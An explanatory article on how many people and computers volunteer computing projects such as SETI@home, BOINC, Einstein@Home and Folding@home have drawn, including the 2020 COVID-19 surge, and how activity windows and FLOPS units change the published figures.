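# How many computers volunteer projects have drawn, from SETI@home to Folding@home's COVID-19 surge, and what that implies for AI training

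## What is volunteer computing, and what do its participation figures count?

Volunteer computing uses privately owned computers, lent without pay, to run research calculations. The practice goes back to January 1996, when the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) began using its members' machines to search for a rare kind of prime number. In 1997 distributed.net did the same for codebreaking.

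Two later projects made the idea widely known. SETI@home, based at the University of California, Berkeley, searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. It used several hundred thousand home computers, according to *SETI@home* (2025), a paper on its findings. Folding@home, which began at Stanford, simulates how proteins fold into their working shapes. It has its own software, while most other projects run on BOINC, an open-source system that a Berkeley team began developing in 2002.

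### How a project works

A volunteer installs a program, called the client, which requests work from the project's server. The server sends back a work unit, a self-contained piece of the calculation. The client runs it, uploads the result and requests another. The client starts every connection and uses the same protocol as web browsers, so it works behind most home and office firewalls.

Work units are small. One SETI@home unit holds 107 seconds of telescope data from a band of radio frequencies 9.7 kHz wide, according to *SETI@home* (2025), a companion paper on the project's data collection. In *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), Larson, Snow and colleagues say the ideal calculation for home computers fits in 32 MB of memory, needs only about 100 KB of data transfer, and keeps a processor busy for several hours to a few days.

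The client is supposed to avoid interfering with the volunteer's use of the computer. BOINC runs most jobs at the lowest process priority, so a work unit gets only the processor time that the volunteer's own programs leave unused (Anderson, *BOINC*, 2018). Jobs on a graphics processor (GPU) run at normal priority because they perform poorly at low priority. Volunteers can also restrict the hours of computing or have the client stop whenever someone is using the computer. Stopping was the default in early 2006, but *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, by Anderson and Fedak, found that 71.9% of SETI@home's users had changed the setting to let the client keep running.

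Projects can't rely on any one of these machines, because owners switch them off, lose interest, or buy a new computer and forget to reinstall the client. Projects call this continual turnover "churn". BOINC's design treats everything except the project's central servers as unreliable and possibly malicious, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), a paper from one of the larger BOINC projects. Each work unit therefore has a deadline, often a few weeks away when the researchers are in no hurry. If the deadline passes with no result, the server assumes the unit is lost and sends a copy to another machine.

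A returned result may still be wrong because of faulty hardware or a cheating volunteer. The usual remedy is replication, in which the server sends the same unit to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if their answers match. If they don't, it sends out a third copy, and so on up to a limit. Correct answers can also differ, because different processors round numbers differently, and in many physical simulations a tiny rounding difference grows into a large one. For those simulations, BOINC can send every copy of a unit to machines of the same type.

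Replicating every job cuts a project's useful capacity by at least half, as Anderson notes. To reduce this loss, BOINC records how many results in a row from each machine have passed the check. Once a machine has a long enough record, the server checks its work only occasionally, which recovers most of the lost capacity. Larson and colleagues describe a different safeguard, digital signatures, which show that the project's own client produced a result and that nobody altered it on the way. However, signatures can't detect a processor's arithmetic errors.

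Volunteer computing works only because the units are independent. If one unit depended on another's result, a single closed laptop could hold up the whole calculation. Communication between volunteers' machines is also thousands of times slower than inside a supercomputer, according to Larson and colleagues.

Protein folding looked like a bad fit for volunteer computing because a simulation is one long chain of steps, each of which starts from the last. A processor of the time could simulate about a nanosecond of motion per day. Even the fastest proteins take tens of microseconds to fold, so simulating one fold would have taken a single processor decades.

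The Folding@home group used probability theory to get around the problem. In the simplest case, a protein folds when a chance fluctuation carries it over a single energy barrier. If this happens at rate *k*, the probability density for folding at time *t* is *k* exp(−*kt*), and the average wait is 1/*k*. If *M* separate simulations run at once, the density for the first one to fold is *Mk* exp(−*Mkt*), so the average wait is *M* times shorter. By the group's estimate, a job that takes 30 years on one processor takes about 10 days on 1,000, and the simulations don't have to exchange data while they run. For proteins with several barriers, when the first simulation crosses a barrier, the server restarts all the others from that point.

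Many calculations don't break up like this. As of 2018, BOINC had no direct support for sets of jobs that depend on one another.

### What the figures count

Published figures for the same project can differ by a factor of two, or of more than thirty, depending on what they count.

The largest gap is between registered participants, meaning everyone who ever signed up, and active ones, who returned work within some recent period. In *3832 new hosts per day?*, a forum thread at the protein-structure project Rosetta@home, a volunteer copied figures from two of the project's pages. The home page listed 1,366,118 users, but the server status page showed that only 39,520, or about 3%, had recent credit. Credit is the points that BOINC grants for completed work. Folding@home had a smaller gap. An early copy of its statistics table, in Coding Horror's *Folding*, lists 1,626,609 Windows processors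 in total and 160,173 active ones.

A host is one computer enrolled in a project, and a volunteer may have several. In SETI@home's active pool of February 2006, Anderson and Fedak counted about 1.8 hosts per person, but the distribution was lopsided. Nearly three-quarters of the volunteers had a single machine, yet most of the machines belonged to people with more than one, and the top volunteer had 2,987. Host counts are also slightly imprecise, because resetting the client on a computer retires one host from the records and creates another. A poster in the Rosetta@home thread described a man who builds supercomputers and tests them on BOINC projects with every processor core set up as a separate PC. This is hearsay, but a raw host count can't rule it out.

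A modern processor contains several cores, each able to run its own calculation, and some projects publish the number of cores because it is larger. In March 2020 Folding@home's statistics page listed 386,529 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 2,970,711 CPU cores, according to volunteers who copied the numbers into the forum thread *F@H OS Stats*. A reader who took cores for computers would overstate the turnout nearly eightfold. Projects usually list GPUs separately, and adding them to the CPU total counts many computers twice.

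People also compare figures from different categories without noticing. In *Active users*, a post on the Folding@home forum, billford pointed out that his personal page ranked him among 1,699,341 donors, while the project's front page listed 282,750 computers currently in use. The donor figure included everyone who had ever taken part.

None of these counts measures computing power, because machines differ so much. In the Coding Horror table, 26,911 active PlayStation 3 consoles supplied 659 teraFLOPS, while 160,173 active Windows processors supplied 152. By these figures, one console supplied as much computing power as about 26 PCs.

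A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s, also written FLOPS with a capital S, is the number of such operations per second. A teraFLOPS is 10^12 operations per second, a petaFLOPS 10^15 and an exaFLOPS 10^18. AI developers give the size of a training run as a total number of operations, in FLOP, whereas volunteer projects advertise a rate. Multiplying a rate by the number of seconds it is sustained gives the total, so one petaFLOPS sustained for a day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

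Whether a stated speed is theoretical or delivered makes a large difference too. Theoretical speed is what the hardware could do if it ran flat out. BOINC estimates it from a short benchmark for processors, and from the number of cores and the clock rate for GPUs. For SETI@home on February 10, 2006, Anderson and Fedak put the combined benchmark speed of the active hosts at 535 teraFLOPS, and then worked through the losses:

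- The client was running 81% of the time, and for 84% of that time the volunteer's settings allowed it to compute. Multiplied together these give an availability (the share of time a machine is on and free to compute for the project) of about 68%.
- Other programs took about a tenth of the processor time.
- Some volunteers split their machines between projects, which left SETI@home with 92% on average.
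- Checking every result on a second machine halved what remained.

The product is 0.28, or 149.8 teraFLOPS. Even this was a potential rate, and the paper's conclusion puts the sustained rate at 95.5.

Chips also seldom reach their theoretical speed, since they spend time waiting for data from memory. The share of that speed a chip reaches is its utilization, which Anderson says is typically much lower for GPUs than for ordinary processors.

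BOINC calculates its published speed from completed work, which makes it a better guide than any sum over hardware. The website's code divides the credit that all projects granted in a day by 200 million to get the speed in petaFLOPS, so 200 credits represent a day's work at one gigaFLOPS (10^9 operations per second). Anderson puts the same day's work at one credit, but the published total uses the figure in the code. Credit is only an estimate of the operations performed. For many applications, BOINC multiplies running time by theoretical speed, then scales the result to the most efficient version of the program. I expect these estimates tend to be too high.

 

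Folding@home publishes its speed in both native and x86-equivalent FLOPS. Native FLOPS count the operations that the hardware performs, while x86-equivalent FLOPS count those that an ordinary PC (x86) processor would need for the same work. The two differ because a GPU can do some calculations in one step that take an x86 processor many. Folding@home's question-and-answer page, *FLOPS*, lists an exponential as one operation on a GPU and 20 on an x86 processor, and a square root as one on a GPU and 15 on an x86 processor. Such functions make up only about a tenth of the instructions, so the overall gap is closer to a factor of two. For example, the March 2020 page in *F@H OS Stats* lists 473,938 native teraFLOPS and 958,011 x86-equivalent teraFLOPS for the same machines.

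When Folding@home announced the second column, in a post also called *FLOPS*, it said that its first counts had been deliberately conservative and that the new ones would raise the total. The x86-equivalent figure is a fair measure of how many ordinary processors the network could replace, but the native figure is the closer match for a comparison with the GPUs that train AI models.

### How the activity window changes a count

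A count of "active" computers can be interpreted only if it states the activity window, the period within which a machine must have returned work to count. There is no standard window. Anderson and Fedak used two weeks. BOINC's server software can list computers active in the past 30 days, as Debian's copy of *hosts_user.php* shows. The statistics site BOINCstats also used 30 days, according to a volunteer in *How many active crunchers are there currently?* (2012). Folding@home's statistics page used 50 days in spring 2020, as volunteers explained in the forum thread *Statistics (not the usual...)*, though the project's data service also offered a single-day count.

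Suppose that 1,000 machines join a project every day and each stays for 10 days, returning work throughout. The number present at any moment is the arrival rate times the average stay, a rule that Anderson and Fedak state for BOINC hosts, so this project has 10,000 machines at a time. A count of machines that returned work in the past 3 days also includes the 3,000 that left during that period, for a total of 13,000. A 50-day count includes 50,000 departed machines and totals 60,000, six times the number present.

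In general, the count equals the arrival rate multiplied by the sum of the average stay and the window, so the error depends on how long people stay. The table adds a second case with an average stay of 91 days, which Anderson and Fedak measured for SETI@home hosts that had stopped contacting the project. That figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out the machines still running.

| Activity window | Count if machines stay 10 days | Count if machines stay 91 days |
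| --- | --- | --- |
| None (present now) | 10,000 | 91,000 |
| 1 day | 11,000 | 92,000 |
| 3 days | 13,000 | 94,000 |
| 14 days | 24,000 | 105,000 |
| 30 days | 40,000 | 121,000 |
| 50 days | 60,000 | 141,000 |

The 50-day window overstates the number present by about 55% when the population is settled. When people join and leave quickly, most of those it counts have already left.

A long window also delays the appearance of a fall. If recruitment suddenly stops in the 10-day case, the last machine leaves 10 days later. On that day the 3-day count still includes 3,000 machines and the 50-day count includes 50,000. The 50-day count doesn't reach zero until day 60. Similarly, if the project starts from nothing, the number of machines present levels off after 10 days, while the 50-day count keeps rising for another seven weeks.

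It isn't clear how much this inflation affected Folding@home's speed figures. One volunteer in the thread *Statistics (not the usual...)* took the published speed to be the total capacity of all clients that had returned work in the past 50 days, including dropouts, duplicates and some very large machines that joined briefly and left. A site administrator replied that the project calculated the speed from the operations needed to complete the returned work units, but nobody there settled the matter.

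These distinctions matter because participation figures are the main evidence of how much idle computing power people will lend. The relevant quantity is the mobilized fraction, which is the computing power a project receives divided by the power of all the machines that could have taken part.

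## How many people and machines did SETI@home and the BOINC projects draw?

More than five million people signed up for SETI@home between 1999 and 2020, but the number taking part at any one time peaked at about a million. By its final year the project had about 140,000 active computers. BOINC as a whole has also shrunk, to 25,314 active participants across all its projects on August 13, 2026. Their machines still deliver more than 200 times the computing power that SETI@home had in the early 2000s, because home computers have become much faster.

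### SETI@home from 1999 to 2020

The Berkeley team announced SETI@home in 1998, and about 400,000 people pre-registered over the following year. About 200,000 people installed the client within a week of its release in May 1999. By August 2002 the project had 3.91 million participants in 226 countries, about half of them in the United States. These figures appear in *Public Response* (Ertelt, 2005), a wiki page at Humboldt University in Berlin.

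The 3.91 million figure counts registrations, and far fewer people were active. According to the team's paper on data collection, *SETI@home*, the launch attracted worldwide media coverage for about a year, and active participants peaked at about one million. Their number gradually fell when the coverage subsided.

Registrations still kept rising. Guinness World Records' *Largest distributed computing project* lists 4,320,471 users on March 18, 2003, about 410,000 more than in August 2002. Nearly 60,000 people a month were signing up, but the active population was shrinking, so even more were leaving.

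The amount of work volunteers returned is another check on turnout. In the 12 months from July 2001, they processed 221 million work units, at an average speed of 27.35 teraFLOPS. A 500 MHz Pentium II, an ordinary home processor of the period, needed about 10 hours per unit, so about 250,000 such machines running day and night could have done the same work in a year. Divided among 3.91 million people, the work comes to only about an hour and a half of computing per person per day, so most of them had probably stopped taking part.

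SETI@home also had more volunteers than it needed. The telescope recorded data at a fixed rate and the server never turned away a client, so extra volunteers led to more duplicate copies of each unit. In response, the team revised the client software to analyze each unit more thoroughly.

In *Going public*, Anderson (2004) put SETI@home at about a million PCs and more than 60 teraFLOPS. The project moved to BOINC in 2005, and volunteers had to install a new program to stay. On October 25, 2005, partway through the move, Ertelt found 232,420 users with 494,090 computers on the BOINC version, a count that leaves out volunteers who had not yet switched. *Astrophysics in 2006* (2007), a review of the year's research, reported just under 600,000 participants on more than 1.3 million computers as of February 7, 2007.

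The last two counts are almost certainly registered totals, because *SETI@home* reports about 350,000 active computers in 2006. Without that figure, the counts would suggest that the project was growing quickly.

If the 2004 figure of about one million is right, SETI@home lost about 650,000 machines in roughly two years and only about 210,000 in the next 14. The change of software probably explains much of the early loss, since people who had installed the old client and forgotten about it would have dropped out. But the 2004 figure has no stated limit on how recently a machine had to be active to be counted, so the real drop may have been smaller.

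SETI@home stopped sending out work on March 31, 2020, so that the researchers could focus on analyzing the results they already had, according to the volunteer site BOINC Synergy. It didn't stop for lack of volunteers, as about 140,000 computers were active that year. Anderson and Fedak's 2006 ratio of 1.8 computers per person would make that about 80,000 people.

Published lifetime totals vary. *Searching for E.T. and the Cure for Cancer*, Charlene Anderson's 2006 article for the Planetary Society, gives nearly six million participants. *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011) gives "over 5 million". BOINC Synergy lists 5.2 million "at its peak", but this must be a cumulative figure, because the active peak was about one million. Even the lowest of these totals is five times the number of people active at the peak. Assuming the same ratio of computers to people, it is more than 25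 times the number active in 2006 and more than 60 times the number in 2020.

### Totals for BOINC as a whole

Einstein@Home searches for neutron stars in radio and gravitational-wave data. *Einstein@Home Discovery of 24 Pulsars in the Parkes Multi-beam Pulsar Survey* (Knispel, Eatough and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 48,000 volunteers contributed in an average week, on roughly 150,000 computers. The project sustained about one petaFLOPS.

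More than 330,000 people had contributed to Einstein@Home since 2005, so about one in seven was active in a given week. The weekly count may miss some people who were still taking part, because volunteers had two weeks to return each unit.

A volunteer reconstructed the number of active users across all of BOINC from archived copies of BOINCstats. The resulting blog post, *BOINC - Active user trend*, shows a fall of 112,013, or almost 40%, over about five years, with temporary peaks at a few projects removed. This implies a drop from about 280,000 users to about 170,000. The post is undated, but its data run to about 2017.

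Two papers from 2018 give totals that look hard to reconcile. In December 2018, Anderson reported about 700,000 active devices with 4 million processor cores and 560,000 GPUs, delivering 93 petaFLOPS. He reported about 200,000 volunteers, down from about a million in 1999–2001. *Personal Volunteer Computing* (Lavoie and Hendren, 2018) gave 175,000 active volunteers, 858,000 active computers and 22.6 petaFLOPS.

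The two estimates of the number of people are close, and both fit the trend in the blog post. The computer counts differ by about a fifth, which could be because they use different dates or different periods for counting a computer as active. The speeds differ by a factor of four.

The most obvious explanation is that the two totals differ in scope. Lavoie and Hendren give theirs for BOINC alone, while Anderson attributes his to volunteer computing projects in general, which could include Folding@home. Anderson also puts SETI@home, Einstein@Home and Rosetta@home at only about one petaFLOPS each. If some of BOINC's best-known projects were that small, 93 petaFLOPS would be a lot for BOINC alone.

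But Anderson's device total is smaller than a BOINC-only total, although adding Folding@home should have made it larger.

The hardware doesn't settle the question either. Anderson gives an average CPU speed of 16.5 gigaFLOPS per device, or about 12 petaFLOPS for 700,000 devices. The other 81 petaFLOPS would require about 145 gigaFLOPS from each GPU. BOINC's machines could have reached that speed, which was roughly 5% of the theoretical speed of a typical new computer at the time.

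Little-known projects can also report very high speeds. In March 2020, statistics for Collatz Conjecture, a BOINC project on an unsolved problem in mathematics, showed 18.5 petaFLOPS from 4,409 processing units. Its speed per unit was about a thousand times SETI@home's speed per computer. Some of the gap probably comes from generous credit rather than faster hardware.

I think Anderson's total probably includes computing from outside BOINC, but I'm not confident. The 22.6 petaFLOPS figure is safer for BOINC alone and is the right one to compare with later BOINC totals.

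On August 13, 2026, the total was 25,314 active participants on 130,853 active computers, with an average speed of 15.2 petaFLOPS. The numbers of people and computers had both fallen by about 85% from Lavoie and Hendren's figures.

Part of that fall may come from a change in record-keeping. Statistics sites add up data that each project exports. In the forum thread *What happened to Einstein@Home in December 2018?*, a volunteer noted that the project's exported user count had dropped from 468,000 to 3,700 in a month. Another volunteer explained that Einstein@Home had begun asking people to opt in to the export, to comply with the European Union's data protection law (GDPR). Anyone who hadn't opted in was dropped from the list, even if they were still computing.

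The decline would be steep even after a large correction. If the 2026 total omits every Einstein@Home volunteer, and the project still has the 48,000 a week it had in 2013, the corrected total would be about 73,000 people, less than half the 2018 number. The counts for a few other projects may also have gaps.

Counts from a project's own server avoid the problem, but they cover only that project. GPUGRID, which runs molecular simulations on GPUs, listed 1,754 active computers in 2026.

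The table puts the main counts in order of date. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Date | Project | People | Computers | Type of count | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998–99 | SETI@home | 400,000 | – | Pre-registered | – |
| May 1999 | SETI@home | 200,000 | – | Installed the client in the first week | – |
| About 2000 | SETI@home | 1 million | – | Active, at the peak | – |
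| August 2002 | SETI@home | 3.91 million | – | Registered | 27.35 teraFLOPS (12 months from July 2001) |
| March 2003 | SETI@home | 4.32 million | – | Registered | – |
| September 2004 | SETI@home | – | 1 million | Described as running | Over 60 teraFLOPS |
| October 2005 | SETI@home, BOINC version only | 232,420 | 494,090 | Probably registered | – |
| 2006 | SETI@home | – | 350,000 | Active | 100 teraFLOPS |
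| February 2007 | SETI@home, BOINC version only | Just under 600,000 | Over 1.3 million | Probably registered | – |
| 2013 | Einstein@Home | 48,000 | 150,000 | Active in an average week | 1 petaFLOPS |
| 2018 | BOINC | 175,000 | 858,000 | Active | 22.6 petaFLOPS |
| December 2018 | Volunteer projects in general | 200,000 | 700,000 | Active | 93 petaFLOPS |
| 2020 | SETI@home | – | 140,000 | Active | 600 teraFLOPS |
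| August 2026 | BOINC | 25,314 | 130,853 | Active | 15.2 petaFLOPS |

### How computing power rose as people left

Between 2006 and 2020, SETI@home lost 60% of its active computers, yet its speed rose from about 100 to 600 teraFLOPS. The average machine therefore delivered about 15 times as much computing power in 2020 as in 2006.

Processors became faster and gained more cores, but graphics chips (GPUs) made a bigger difference. From about 2010, SETI@home's volunteers could run its calculations on GPUs, which are roughly 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary processors. On Windows machines, GPU versions of the client did 86% of the computing, according to *SETI@home*. The most heavily used GPU version finished a typical work unit in about 9 minutes, while the processor version took about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The gap between whole machines is smaller, because most processors have several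 cores. Android devices contributed only 0.4% of the project's computing.

Even earlier, a small number of GPUs could make a large difference. In 2013, about 13,600 of Einstein@Home's 150,000 computers, or 9%, used GPUs. Knispel and colleagues estimated that a GPU finished a pulsar-search task 10 to 20 times faster than a CPU. At that rate, those GPUs could do the work of 136,000 to 272,000 CPU cores.

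The remaining volunteers also tended to own better equipment. SETI@home published rankings of its top contributors, and some people responded by enrolling more computers or buying machines with several GPUs just for the project. Volunteers with programming skills wrote faster versions of the client, many of which the team adopted. By comparison, the project lost very little computing power when someone with one old laptop left.

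SETI@home's speed is uncertain. A steady rise from 100 to 600 teraFLOPS over those 14 years would total about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, but the same paper gives a lifetime total of roughly 6 × 10^23. Nearly all of those operations must have come after 2005, which implies an average of about 1.4 petaFLOPS from 2006 to 2020. Anderson's estimate of about one petaFLOPS in 2018 lies between 600 teraFLOPS and that average.

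*Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* gives a speed of 3.5 petaFLOPS, which looks too high, at least as a long-run average. At that rate, the project would have reached its lifetime total in about five and a half years. The speed may have peaked in the middle of the period, or the estimates may count operations differently. A range of 0.6 to 1.4 petaFLOPS seems reasonable for the project's later years.

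Between 2018 and 2026, BOINC's speed per computer rose from about 26 gigaFLOPS to 116, but it lost so many computers that its total speed fell by about a third.

### Why the number of volunteers fell

Anderson thinks the causes are likely inherent in BOINC's original model. He and his colleagues expected scientists to keep starting projects and the volunteer population to grow with them. Instead, the set of projects stayed mostly the same. Running a typical project costs on the order of $100,000 a year, and its scientists have no guarantee that anyone will join. Each project is also a separate brand, which makes volunteer computing as a whole confusing to publicize. Volunteers tend to stay with the projects they know, so new projects struggle to attract them.

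There is some evidence for each part of this account except the effect of separate brands. Anderson counted about 30 volunteer projects in 2018, and BOINC's official list had 26 in February 2026, so the field hasn't grown much. The evidence for loyalty is that SETI@home's computers spent an average of 92% of their BOINC time on it in 2006. BOINC's developers also found early on that people who had built up credit on one project were reluctant to start from zero on another, so they added up each volunteer's credit across projects.

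One volunteer in the Einstein@Home thread recalled that when SETI@home closed in 2020, many participants turned off the BOINC client rather than switch to another BOINC project, as you would expect if volunteers are loyal to a single project. The totals are consistent with that recollection, since all of BOINC had fewer active computers in August 2026 than SETI@home alone had in 2020.

SETI@home's numbers began to fall once the launch publicity faded, several years before the first BOINC project opened in 2004, so competition between brands can't explain the start of the decline. The loss of media attention fits the timing better, and Anderson also notes that volunteer computing has had little coverage since 2001.

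Later publicity didn't restore the number of volunteers. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted their own branded version of the BOINC client, and Anderson reports that none produced a significant long-term increase in volunteers. The charts in *BOINC - Active user trend* show jumps in users at Rosetta@home in August 2014, March 2015 and October 2016, but each time the extra users were gone within a few months.

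*Quantifying online citizen science*, a study in PLOS ONE, partly tests Anderson's explanation. It compares the number of accounts created since 1999 in three kinds of online project, which it calls computing, sensing and analyzing. Computing projects hardly grew, while growth in sensing projects was accelerating. Part of each growth curve is a straight line drawn across a gap in the data, so the exact shape is uncertain.

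The flat curve for computing supports Anderson's view that BOINC failed to draw in new people. A project that few people join will shrink even if its members stay as long as before. The growth in sensing also makes it unlikely that the public lost interest in helping scientists online. But it's impossible to tell from the study which of Anderson's reasons are right, because a static set of projects, confusing brands and a lack of press coverage would all lead to few new accounts. Account totals also don't show whether existing volunteers stay with one project.

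A better test would be to remove the obstacles that Anderson describes, which he and his colleagues tried to do with Science United. This service lets volunteers choose fields of research instead of individual projects, then assigns their computers to suitable projects. It can also promise a new project a certain amount of computing power before its scientists invest any money. BOINC's active population has kept falling since then, though perhaps too few people have heard of Science United for it to make a difference.

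## How large was Folding@home's surge in 2020?

At its peak in spring 2020, Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores that had returned work within the previous three days. The project's scientists estimated their combined speed at 1.01 x86-equivalent exaFLOPS, or roughly half an exaFLOPS in native terms. News reports in mid-April gave 2.4 exaFLOPS because the project's website counted machines over 50 days instead of three. Before the pandemic, about 30,000 devices were taking part.

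### Before the pandemic

Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford launched Folding@home in October 2000. In *Folding@home*, a history of their own project, Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023) trace the idea to Napster, which let people share music files directly from their own computers. Google helped recruit participants by adding a button to its browser toolbar that let people join. Larson and colleagues report that more than 40,000 participants contributed 10,000 CPU-years in roughly the first 12 months. This is equivalent to 10,000 processors running nonstop for a year, or about a quarter of a processor per participant.

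In 2007 the project and Sony released a version for the PlayStation 3 console, which ran until November 6, 2012, according to Folding@home's *Project Timeline*. By the time of the Coding Horror table, the consoles supplied more than four times as much computing power as all the active Windows processors. Voelz and his co-authors say the work with Sony made Folding@home the first petascale computer.

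The Hustle, a business newsletter, relayed a report that the console version brought in 15 million users and that the project was down to 30,000 by January 2020. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the 15 million can only be a total over the five years. Even as a total, it is hard to reconcile with the project's list of everyone who had ever contributed, which had about 1.7 million names in mid-March 2020. Perhaps most console owners never chose a user name.

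The project's speed kept rising after the console version ended, largely because volunteers had started to use GPUs. The first GPU client ran 20 to 30 times faster than the client for ordinary processors. The project had passed 100 petaFLOPS by the time Gregory Bowman took over as director.

The figure of about 30,000 devices at the start of 2020 comes from Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*. The project's statistics page listed far more before its redesign in March 2020. A volunteer recorded the page's totals in *F@H OS Stats* as 110,685 CPUs, with a total speed of 47 native or 99 x86-equivalent petaFLOPS. The page probably included machines active over a longer period than the count of 30,000 did, and it may also have counted some machines more than once.

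### The surge by date

In February 2020, John Chodera's laboratory, a Folding@home partner, began the project's first simulations of proteins from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. On March 13, the GPU maker Nvidia and a Reddit community of PC gamers asked people to donate spare computing power. "That helped a lot," Bowman said in an article that Blockcast carried. Folding@home made its own call for help on March 15, according to Merritt's post on Nvidia's blog, *Virus War Goes Viral*.

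More than 400,000 new devices joined Folding@home within two weeks. *Folding@home now has access to over 470 petaFLOPS of distributed compute power*, by onetheycallEric, gives the same number but calls them volunteers. Many people had more than one device, so the two descriptions can't both be exactly right.

In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (2021), the main paper on the project's pandemic work, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues suggest that people joined because it gave them something to do when they otherwise felt helpless. The Blockcast article adds that SETI@home's closure had left tens of thousands of people looking for another project. But the closure can't explain much of the early growth, because SETI@home kept sending out work until March 31, and most of the 400,000 had joined by then.

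The pandemic didn't affect every project equally. Rosetta@home, which also studies proteins, only doubled its active users between late February and March 25, according to Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus* (2020). Nvidia's appeal may explain part of the difference, since it went to owners of powerful GPUs and named Folding@home.

On March 23, TechPowerUp's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than World's Seven Top Supercomputers Combined* (2020) reported a speed of 470 petaFLOPS. Two days later, the project announced on Twitter that it had passed one exaFLOPS. That day's statistics page listed 593,983 CPUs with 4,630,510 cores and 435,563 GPUs, for a total of about 1.55 exaFLOPS. Shilov's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020) reproduced the full table.

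The two announcements used different units, which made the speed seem to triple within days. The 470 petaFLOPS matches the native speed on the statistics page at the time, while 1.55 exaFLOPS is an x86-equivalent speed. The native speed rose by 62%, from 474 to 768 petaFLOPS, so it was still well short of an exaFLOPS on the day 1.55 exaFLOPS was announced. Comparing the 470 petaFLOPS with the earlier x86-equivalent speed of 99 petaFLOPS would understate the project's growth as about fivefold, when it was about tenfold.

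The website's total kept climbing in April. On April 8, TomJohnson (2020) posted statistics showing 2.36 exaFLOPS in *New Stats Update 4/8/20*, and another volunteer pointed out that the native figure was 1.18 exaFLOPS. The project tweeted on April 13 that it had reached about 2.4 exaFLOPS (Windows Central, *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer*, 2020). A volunteer in the project's forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!* reported 2.6 exaFLOPS by April 17.

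| Date (2020) | Activity window | GPUs | CPU cores | Native exaFLOPS | x86-equivalent exaFLOPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the surge | Probably 50 days | – | 327,712 | 0.047 | 0.099 |
| About March 23 | 50 days | – | 2,970,711 | 0.474 | 0.958 |
| March 25 | 50 days | 435,563 | 4,630,510 | 0.768 | 1.555 |
| April 8 | 50 days | – | – | 1.18 | 2.36 |
| April 13 | 50 days | – | – | – | About 2.4 |
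| Peak (no date given) | 3 days | About 280,000 | 4.8 million | 0.53 (calculated) | 1.01 |

### What the "one million" and "four million" figures count

Merritt wrote that more than a million computers were on the network by late March. That figure probably comes from adding together the CPUs and GPUs on the statistics page, which total 1,029,546 for March 25. A PC that used both its processor and its graphics card would be counted twice in that total. The number of computers was therefore between about 594,000, if every GPU was in a machine whose CPU was also working for the project, and 1.03 million, if none was. The subtitle of Merritt's post gives "as many as 700,000 home PCs", which is within that range.

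Even 594,000 may be too high. One volunteer who posted in *Over 2 exaflops!* had a single PC, but his personal page showed 13 active clients over 50 days and three over seven days. He started the program by hand after every reboot, and the project's system seemed to count each start as a new client. Another poster explained that reinstalling the software had the same effect, although most people probably counted as only one or two clients. Such overcounting would have been more common during the surge, when hundreds of thousands of people were setting up the software for the first time.

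Zimmerman and colleagues give the figure as "over a million devices" in one place and "over a million citizen scientists" in another. Voelz and colleagues say that the user base grew from about 30,000 active users to over a million in a month. The list of everyone who had ever contributed grew from 1.7 million names in mid-March to 2.6 million in mid-April, an increase of about 900,000. It is therefore plausible that a million new people had joined by the end of April, though some of them had already stopped contributing.

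The four million figure is also cumulative. *Folding@home's fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer* (Strait, 2020), a June 25 news release from Washington University in St. Louis, puts the number of devices at "over 4 million to date". Its subtitle describes over 4 million computers as "aiding" the research, as if all of them were still running. They can't have been, because the project had 4.8 million active cores at its peak. That would be an average of 1.2 cores for each of 4 million computers, whereas the CPUs on the March 25 page averaged nearly eight.

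The US National Science Foundation's *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19* reports 4.5 million participants, called "folders", and a network of roughly 30 million CPUs. That would be almost seven whole processors per participant, so the CPUs are more likely to be cores, added up over everyone who had joined.

The project's apparent growth also depends on the choice of count. Zimmerman and colleagues say that its computing power increased around 100-fold, but the website's totals rose about 25-fold, from 0.099 to about 2.5 exaFLOPS. The cumulative number of devices fits a hundredfold increase much better than any of the published speeds do.

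### How much companies and data centers contributed

Dozens of companies supported the project, but most didn't supply computers to process work units. In its review of the year, Folding@home thanks Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, Cisco, VMware and others for helping it expand its own servers. Pure Storage, Seagate and Micron provided storage, while AMD, Intel and Arm helped the software run faster on their chips. Many other firms, including Dell, HP and Best Buy, publicized the project.

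Some organizations ran Folding@home's software on their own machines. La Liga, the Spanish soccer league, turned over a supercomputer it normally used to catch illegal broadcasts of its matches. Washington University's IT office installed the software on desktops that sat unused while staff and students worked from home. Nvidia released a packaged version of the software that data centers could run on spare capacity.

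Data centers probably supplied less than 11% of Folding@home's native speed on March 25. No published figure separates their machines from home computers, but data centers mostly run Linux, and the March 25 table lists operating systems. Linux machines had 10% of the GPUs, 18% of the CPU cores and 11% of the native speed, and many of them must have belonged to home users. The limit is rough because some company machines run Windows, and companies may have contributed more in April.

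Microsoft's most direct contribution was to run some of the early simulations on Azure, its cloud computing service. The researchers wanted to see how the virus's spike protein opens, which happens rarely. They used a method called FAST, which runs a small batch of simulations, ranks the resulting shapes by how promising they are, and starts the next batch from the best ones. For the SARS-CoV-2 spike, 22 rounds on Azure produced about 19 microseconds of simulated motion. Volunteers' machines then started from a range of shapes found in the Azure runs and produced another 1,109 microseconds, so Azure did less than 2% of the simulation for this protein.

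### Whether the servers kept up

Folding@home's servers didn't keep up with the surge at first. The project had only six, at Washington University and two partner institutions. Bowman said they easily handled the first three- to fivefold increase in traffic, but at twenty times the usual level they struggled to write the incoming results to disk. As a result, the project stopped sending out work units. New servers later helped it catch up, according to IPS News, and Voelz and colleagues credit technology companies with resolving the crisis by helping the project expand into the cloud.

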